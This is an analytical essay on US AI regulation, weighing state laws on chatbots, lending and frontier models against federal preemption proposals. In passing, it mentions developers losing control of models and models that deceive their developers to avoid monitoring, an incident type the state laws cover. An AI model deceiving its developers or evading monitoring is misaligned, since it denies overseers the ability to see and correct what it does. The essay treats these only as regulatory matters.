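A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults gives some reason to think safeguards would reduce the distrust. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. But Americans were generally open to medical and administrative uses of AI as long as humans oversaw it. Patients may behave differently in a clinic than their survey answers suggest, and none of these polls compared people's trust before and after a law took effect. A good law on incident reports might even lower trust for a while, because people would read about failures that companies used to keep to themselves.

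Much may depend on who enforces the safeguards. In the California university's survey, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59 per cent distrusted the national government on the same subject. Labow reports that 39 per cent trust neither party to handle AI well. According to Navigator Research, the regulators Americans trust most are independent experts from outside government and the industry. This is a point in favour of the independent safety reviews the council wants, provided the reviewers really are independent.

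The argument is weakest on whether safety rules limit innovation. "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety," Cox said when the principles came out. He is right about rules that are easy to comply with, such as Utah's disclosure duty. But the two-hour daily limit in California's Adam's Law can only work by making children use companion chatbots less. A governor deciding whether to sign a bill like that does have to choose, and the trust argument doesn't help her decide how much innovation to give up.

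Moore himself does not seem to need the race with China to argue for AI rules. In an Axios interview that Curi published three days after the principles, he said, "This is not a question of U.S. versus China," and called it a contest of man against machine. The governors probably cited the race because the White House stresses competition with China and they wanted to answer it in the same terms. But the race is a risky basis for child protection, because a safeguard that slowed American companies would lose its justification. The public seems closer to Moore's view. Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control, workers and innovation, but differed more over competition with other countries.

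### Credible risks and evidence

Stanciuc paraphrases the governors as saying that safeguards should match "credible, evidence-based risks". Neither Stanciuc nor Charles reports a definition of these risks, and the effect of this principle depends largely on what counts as evidence.

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress complaining of AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways" (quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). Most of the new state laws on chatbots that harm children respond to individual deaths. Even this risk, which looks like an easy case, might not qualify if "evidence-based" required a measured effect in a controlled study.

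Few people insist on that. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* supports federal rules on minors and chatbots, including a ban on game-like rewards and a procedure for questions about self-harm. But Google asks for "evidence-backed" guidelines, which means evidence for the remedy, while the council wants evidence that a risk exists. The two-hour limit in Adam's Law passes the council's test fairly easily, but it would be harder to justify under Google's because nobody has shown that the limit helps lonely teenagers. Legislators should want both kinds of evidence, but evidence about a remedy is hard to get until some state has tried it.

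The risk of a catastrophe is harder to demonstrate than harm that has already happened. No AI model has yet contributed to a catastrophe on the scale that California's SB 53 defines, so there are no victims to count. Other evidence includes the break-ins during the security tests of summer 2026 and the warnings of AI executives.

Two leading Republicans with opposite views on AI risk could both endorse the council's wording without changing their minds. According to Gehrke, Trump said that the only safeguard the country needs is a "high IQ" president. Cox told CBS News that the people who know most about AI are the most worried, and that the chance of an existential-scale event was rising faster than expected. InternetUA's *Губернатор Юти Кокс закликав Конгрес США активніше обговорювати ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, adds that he did not support a moratorium on AI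 development or a complete halt.

People who favour early action can point out that governments often regulate dangers before anyone is hurt, as when an inspector acts on a crack in a dam before it causes a flood. Early action can also make financial sense, but that depends on how likely the harm is, which nobody knows. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a $50 million programme of audits would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack in twenty. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the same programme would cost more than it could be expected to save, even if it prevented every attack.

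The same phrase can justify delay, because an opponent of a bill can always ask for better evidence, much as four Democratic governors did in January 2025. Sanders warns that conclusive evidence of harm may arrive too late for regulation to limit it. Moore prefers to act early. He complained to Axios of a fast-moving technology "being protected at a snail's pace", and he has argued that people in Maryland shouldn't have to wait for a disaster. Governors who read the principle more strictly don't have to follow him.

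The most useful part of Stanciuc's paraphrase may be that safeguards should match risks. On that principle, weak evidence can justify a light rule, but a burdensome one needs stronger evidence. Incident reports and independent evaluations are fairly inexpensive for a company with billions in revenue, and they produce the evidence that legislators lack, so refusing to require them until that evidence exists would be circular. Most of what the states have done so far is of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The cap on recursive self-improvement that California officials proposed in November would restrict research directly, so it needs a much stronger case.

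### The Bloomberg interview and regular review

In their interview on *Bloomberg This Weekend*, the four governors asked Congress to work with states on national standards that avoid conflicting rules, according to Stanciuc. Charles focused on a different part of the interview, under the headline "Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI."

The article bases this on a post on X by Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who wrote that the four governors do not think *government* understands AI well enough to regulate it. That is a narrower admission, because a governor may understand AI reasonably well and still know that the state's consumer agency employs no one who could test a model. The post does not quote the governors, so it is unclear whether they meant Congress, their own agencies or both. Cox had said something similar in September. According to InternetUA, he thinks government does not always respond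 correctly to new technology but has to take part in the discussion.

The criticism is still serious, because legislators who misunderstand a technology tend to write rules that don't work. Colorado, for example, replaced its first AI law before any company had to comply with it.

Regular review is the council's best answer. A legislature that expects to make mistakes can arrange to find and correct them. Utah's AI act, for example, had an expiry date, so legislators had to return to it in 2025. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. That definition uses a fixed computing threshold, which will miss more of the models the legislature had in mind as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

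Reviewing AI rules periodically also has problems. Sanders describes a "pacing problem", in which technology changes so quickly that a new law may soon be irrelevant. An annual report followed by a year of debate will not keep up. Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule, and an expiry date can end a protection simply because the legislature was too busy to renew it. If officials could not judge something the first time, they will learn little from looking again without new information, from incident reports or outside evaluators, and staff who can interpret it.

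Charles's objection also applies to the people who want fewer state rules. If government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it, Congress may not understand it well enough to bar states from regulating it for three years, because that decision also depends on predicting how the technology will develop.

### Duplicate and conflicting rules

State rules can duplicate each other without conflicting. Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of a model and someone dies. The developer would have to report the incident to one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois. The deadlines differ, but the developer could meet them all by filing every report by the earliest one. The extra filings would waste staff time but wouldn't make compliance impossible, and a shared form would remove most of the waste.

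A conflict between state laws is harder to fix. New York makes chatbot providers delete age-check data. If another state required them to keep it for a year, a provider would have to run separate systems for the two states. That would be expensive but possible, because a company can treat users in different places differently. But a developer usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so if two states had incompatible rules on training, it could not comply with both. This is a good reason for the council to want federal rules on development.

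As Stanciuc reports it, the principle covers overlap between federal and state rules. Companies complain at least as much about differences among state rules, which R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* blames for higher prices. The National Governors Association hopes its principles will lead states towards a shared approach. States can develop one without Congress by copying each other, as New York did when it borrowed California's thresholds, or through formal compacts, which Sanders recommends.

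### Audits and small companies

A rule that treats every company alike can still favour large companies and keep small ones out of the market. Suppose a state requires every AI developer to pay for an annual audit that costs $500,000. A start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 10 per cent of it on the audit, while a developer with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.01 per cent and might welcome the burden on a smaller competitor.

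A revenue threshold avoids this, so it is clearly the better design under the council's principle. If the duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the large company pays the same as it would without the threshold. The federal draft of June 2026 takes this approach. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face the draft's twice-yearly audits.

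The choice of threshold matters because revenue measures a company's ability to pay, while the computing used in training is a rough measure of what its model can do. A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it has sold anything. A computing test would cover that start-up, but a revenue test would exempt it, even though it could easily afford the audit and its model might be as dangerous as Google's. A computing test would also rarely burden small companies, because very few of them could pay for a training run above the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53.

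Neither test works well for rules about the use of AI. A woman who is denied a loan because of a faulty score is no better off if the lender is small. Exempting small lenders would help them compete, but their customers would lose the protection. A state could instead keep the duty for everyone and make it cheaper to fulfil, for instance by publishing a standard notice that a lender with six employees can copy.

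## Which state laws the principles would protect from federal override

Neither Stanciuc nor Charles reports that the principles name any state law or programme. A governor therefore has to use two tests to work out whether the principles would protect a particular law, such as her state's chatbot law. The first is the council's division of roles between development and use, and the second is the NGA's Principles of Federalism, against which governors will judge any preemption. Both tests would protect most state laws about the use of AI, but they conflict on state laws about frontier models.

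### The line between development and use

According to Charles, the principles call for the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation. States would govern the use of AI "within their own responsibilities", in Stanciuc's paraphrase.

The principles sort laws by the stage at which a risk arises and by how far the harm spreads. The two usually go together. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon endangers the whole country, and that danger begins with the model's training. When a lender uses a model that gets a borrower's income wrong, the harm arises from that use and affects only that borrower.

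Some cases are hard to place on either side of the line between state and federal authority. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis on LawAI's website, describes a Texas act that forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The act regulates development, but states have long prosecuted the crime it is meant to prevent, so Texas could argue that it falls under the states' power to protect people. Conversely, a criminal group might use a finished model to attack power stations in six states. No governor would want to deal with that alone, and it would probably be a federal responsibility because it concerns infrastructure.

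### The NGA's conditions for preemption

The Principles of Federalism are much more exact. According to the text on the National Governors Association's website, governors expect a federal law that overrides state law to meet these conditions:

1. The problem is national in scope, and neither individual states nor regional compacts can deal with it adequately.
2. Congress itself passes the law and clearly states that it intends to preempt.
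3. The law displaces state rules only as far as a clearly stated national objective requires.
4. It accommodates what states have already done, where possible.
5. States with stricter standards may go on enforcing them, and states with similar standards may keep theirs.
6. States may enforce the national standard.

The text also calls preemption "highly discouraged" in areas of traditional state responsibility, including public health and safety, education, insurance, criminal justice and the regulation of business. Almost any AI law falls into at least one of these areas. California's rule on insurers' medical decisions concerns both health and insurance, and Colorado's act on lending software regulates business. Even a law on catastrophic risk concerns public safety, so the list does little to separate laws that Congress should leave alone from those it may override.

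The second condition is stricter than the law. Courts have long held that a federal agency's regulation can displace state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary power. Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried this route by asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The governors agree with EPIC on what should happen, but a court's decision would depend on what powers Congress has already given the agency.

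The Principles would also limit the conditions the federal government can attach to grants, using requirements much like those the Supreme Court applies. A threat to withdraw rural broadband money because a state regulates chatbots would fail at least the requirement that conditions relate to the programme's purpose.

### The White House framework

The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would override far more state law than the council's division of roles allows. Besides preempting burdensome state laws, it would bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development crosses state lines and affects national security. It would also stop states from punishing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

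The framework exempts three kinds of state law. States could still enforce general laws against AI companies, such as those on fraud, consumer protection and child abuse. They could use zoning to decide where companies build data centres. They could also set rules for their own use of AI, for instance in policing or schools.

The framework would not let a state unduly burden the use of AI for something that is lawful without it. This is the most important part for consumers and workers. Suppose a college in Colorado rejects an applicant. Colorado's act requires an explanation if a model's score materially influences the decision, but not if an admissions officer makes it alone. The college could argue that the act burdens a lawful activity only because it used software. Utah's disclosure rule and the notice that Illinois requires from employers could face the same argument, since both apply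 only when a business uses AI.

The governors would leave all three laws to the states. So the council and the administration agree fairly closely on development, and their dispute is mostly about use. The framework leaves some other questions to federal institutions, according to the National Governors Association's summary. Courts would continue to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and Congress would consider a federal approach to unauthorised digital replicas, a subject Tennessee's voice-cloning law already covers.

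### The Great American AI Act

The bill comes closer to the council's line. Obernolte and Trahan released it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors publish to collect comments before introducing a bill. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that states could neither enforce existing laws of this kind nor pass new ones. They would keep their general laws and could regulate what happens after deployment, including how companies distribute, offer and use AI systems.

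The draft defines development as what a developer does, or directs others to do, with a model before deploying it. This includes setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model (adjusting it with further training), and deciding whether it is ready for release.

In a document published with the draft, Trahan's office named some of the laws it expected the bill to preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that they include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the state's watermark law. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it, so California could no longer enforce SB 53. State attorneys general could, however,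 enforce the federal standards that replaced it.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. According to the sponsors' summary, the act's national standards on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk would avoid a patchwork of state rules (reported in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Charles reports that the major pieces of the package were still waiting for floor action on 22 November.

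Obernolte hopes to pass the package before the end of the year, which would require both the House and Senate to act within weeks. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Trump's signature is also uncertain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the draft would impose fines of up to $1 million a day. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supports the effort but objects to what it calls an "aggressive auditing regime". The governors therefore have to watch for a compromise that keeps the preemption but weakens the audits.

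### How the state laws would fare

The table applies the governors' two tests and both federal proposals to the main state laws and programmes. The bill's column follows the wording of the June draft. "At risk" means a company would have a serious argument against the law, though a court might still reject that argument.

| State law or programme | Development or use | Governors' tests | White House framework | Great American AI Act |
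|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120, on insurers' medical decisions | Use | Protected | At risk | Survives |
| Utah's AI disclosure act | Use | Protected | At risk | Survives |
| Colorado's act on consequential decisions | Mostly use | Protected | At risk | Disputed |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | Use | Protected | Notice at risk, discrimination ban safer | Probably survives |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, on voice cloning | Use | Protected | Depends on any federal law on replicas | Probably survives |
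| Companion-chatbot laws, such as California's and Georgia's | Use, with some product design | Protected | At risk | Partly in doubt |
| New York's LOADinG Act, on state agencies | The state's own use | Protected | Exempt | Survives |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, on frontier models | Mostly development | Tests disagree | Falls | Falls |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Development | Tests disagree | Falls | Falls |
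| Texas's ban on building systems for child abuse images | Development | Probably protected | Falls, but general criminal law survives | Falls, but general criminal law survives |
| Job training, such as Maryland's EARN | Neither | Nothing to preempt | Nothing to preempt | Nothing to preempt |

Colorado's place in the table is debatable. Bullock thinks the bill would almost certainly preempt the act. That seems too strong for the duties a lender owes a borrower. The lender can send a notice, correct a wrong income figure and have an employee review a refusal without changing how anyone trained the model. The bill expressly leaves the use of AI systems to the states, and these duties concern use. Bullock's conclusion is more convincing for duties on the company that built the model, especially those it must fulfil before release. A court could strike out such a duty and leave the borrower's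 rights in place.

The Illinois employment law is easier to defend because it regulates the employer, who can stop using a biased program or ignore its ranking. The developer may retrain the program to keep its customers, but the law does not require it to.

### Are the state frontier laws exposed?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate the companies that develop frontier models, which the council's division of federal and state responsibilities leaves largely to the federal government. On that test alone, Congress could take over the whole subject, and the governors would have little basis to object.

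They could reply that assigning a task to the federal government does not bar states from doing it too. Federal and state prosecutors both pursue fraud, for instance. The principle, as reported, assigns the lead on development but does not require states to withdraw. In February, Nextgov also reported that Cox, one of the council's leaders, supported state authority over aspects of both development and deployment.

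The Principles of Federalism give the frontier laws better protection. The bill would meet some of the NGA's conditions, since Congress itself would be acting, in clear words, and states could help enforce the law. But it would not let states keep similar or stricter standards. For example, if a developer lost control of a model and someone was injured, the NGA's conditions would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting the incident. The bill would replace that deadline with 15 days, unless there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

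The federal draft is stricter in other ways, such as its twice-yearly audits. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require that anyone was harmed. This could close the gap in SB 53 on stolen model weights. But the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring, which the state laws cover.

A federal minimum would combine the stricter parts of both, but developers might have to file duplicate reports, which the council wants to avoid. California and New York can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own, but New York could hardly treat a 15-day deadline as equivalent to its 72-hour one. Congress could avoid most of the duplication by adopting the 72-hour deadline and adding deception to its list of incidents, since the states would then have little reason to ask for separate reports.

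In a negotiation, the governors are still most likely to give up the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois passed them, and none of the council's four leaders governs those states. The X post that Charles reproduces describes the council as opposing a *broad* override of state AI laws, which doesn't rule out accepting a narrow one. If the leaders follow the Principles of Federalism strictly, they will oppose the bill's preemption clause even where it covers only frontier models, but if they follow their division of roles, they might accept it in return for strong federal audits.

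### A chatbot law that dictates product design

California's Adam's Law protects children who use chatbots, so the council would leave it to the states. But the law also requires companies to make the chatbots behave in certain ways, and a company may have to change the model to comply.

Suppose a company trains its own model and offers it to Californian teenagers as a companion. Three of its duties would fare differently under the federal bill:

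- The chatbot must stop after two hours a day. The company can do this with a timer in the app, which has nothing to do with training, so the duty should survive.
- The chatbot must not express romantic interest in a child. The company could add a written instruction to the model or a filter that blocks such messages. It could also fine-tune the model, which the bill counts as development if it happens before deployment.
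- The company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot. This looks like the bill's own example of deciding whether a model is ready for release, so the duty is in real danger.

The rule on romance is the hardest case. Much depends on whether courts would look only at what the law says or also at what it makes companies do. Bullock expects them to look at its effects. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to reason from similar wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had framed the ban as a rule about sales, but the Court held that it worked as a command to slaughterhouses and was preempted.

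By the same reasoning, a company could argue that a ban on romantic replies is a command to retrain its model. This argument works only if retraining is the only realistic way to comply, so it fails if a filter catches nearly every such message. But if teenagers quickly learn to get around the filter, the company may have to retrain, and the law becomes easier to attack. California would therefore be most at risk of losing its rule when cheaper safeguards had failed.

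The result could also depend on who built the model. A start-up that rents a finished model from another company might not count as a developer, because it has not trained the model and is checking a product when it assesses its chatbot before release. The same law could then apply to the start-up but not to the larger company that supplied the model. That would be hard to reconcile with the council's wish for rules that do not favour large companies.

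The Future of Privacy Forum draws a similar distinction. It expects that laws about how companies offer chatbots to the public will be easier to preserve than laws that change how a model is trained, tested or designed before release. This leaves some doubt about whether the principles would protect state bans on sexualised chatbots, Cox's own example.

Congress could remove much of the doubt with one sentence stating that a law about how a product treats its users is a law on use, even if a developer has to change its model to comply. Companies would object that states could then regulate training indirectly. They would be partly right, because a state could demand behaviour that no existing training method can produce. Congress could deal with that by letting states set standards for how a chatbot treats people while forbidding them to prescribe the training method.

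### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption often begin with the cost of complying with many different state laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft comes amid a "growing patchwork" of state AI laws. The best-known cost estimate comes from an earlier dispute over privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that if every state had its own privacy law, businesses could spend more than $1 trillion over ten years complying with the laws of other states, with small businesses bearing at least $200 billion of that.

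The estimate is a poor guide to the bill's effect on costs, because privacy laws apply to many ordinary businesses that keep customer data, while the most demanding duties in the frontier laws fall on a few large developers. The frontier laws are also very similar to one another. Costs are more likely to add up under laws on how AI is used, because a national lender might have to design different notices for Colorado, California and every state that follows them. The bill would leave the laws on use in force, so the cost argument supports the White House framework better than the bill.

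A better argument for the bill is that one state can set rules for everyone else. If California orders a change in training, a developer will probably make it for all its customers, including those in Indiana, who had no vote in California. The Constitution does not necessarily prevent this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in cramped pens, though nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. Unlike in the slaughterhouse case, no federal law overrode the ban. If people in other states object to California's influence over AI, Congress can limit it.

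The federal government also has expertise and legal powers that states lack. Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, which Bullock thinks are necessary to stop auditors from being lenient with the developers who pay them. Under the federal draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and could revoke their licences. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the safety plans that developers publish. SB 53 sets no such minimum, and xAI complies with it by publishing a plan that Bullock calls "barebones".

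National security makes the need for federal law more urgent. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its power over exports to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a new model, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock argues that an emergency order like this, with no due process for the company, shows why Congress needs to write a proper procedure, which no state could do for a matter of national security.

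This is a strong case for federal rules, but it doesn't show that Congress has to override the state ones. Congress could give the center all of these powers and leave SB 53 in place. The argument from competition with China doesn't show that preemption is necessary either. Conflicting rules on training could slow American developers, but current state laws mostly require plans, reports and audits. If xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a few general statements, the law is probably not slowing it much. The better reason to preempt now is to block laws that states might pass next, such as the cap on recursive self-improvement that California officials have proposed.

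### The states' reply

States can point out that they have been passing laws while Congress has been promising a national standard. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. Bullock notes that some of the federal draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's SB 53. If Congress had banned state AI laws in 2025, it would have had no working state law to use as a model.

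Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related objection in Roll Call. He says the bill would turn the current "floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. A state that discovered a new danger in 2028 could not pass a law on model development to deal with it, however serious the danger. It would have to persuade Congress, which has had much more trouble passing AI laws than state legislatures have.

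The sponsors released the draft before the security-test accidents of summer 2026. If Congress had enacted it on the day of its release, states could not have responded to those accidents with new rules on testing until June 2029, three years after enactment. They would have had to rely on the federal rules, and the first federal audits might not have taken place until June 2027.

The draft's three-year limit is meant to reassure states that they will get their powers back, but the draft would also end the authority of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three years. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and then failed to renew it, states would regain their powers in December 2029, just as the federal auditing system lost the agency that runs it. States could probably enforce their old laws again, but those laws would date from 2025 and 2026 because legislatures could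 not have passed replacements in the meantime.

Bullock supports most of the federal framework but concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He would accept a narrower exchange, in which Congress preempts only the state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier models and replaces them with stronger federal ones. He expects that most of the AI safety community, and other critics such as child-safety advocates, would then stop opposing the bill. The narrower exchange would protect Texas's ban and the chatbot laws, and it would fit the council's division of roles almost exactly. But it would not meet the NGA's condition that states may keep stricter standards, so the governors would have to decide whether a federal audit system is worth an exception to that condition.
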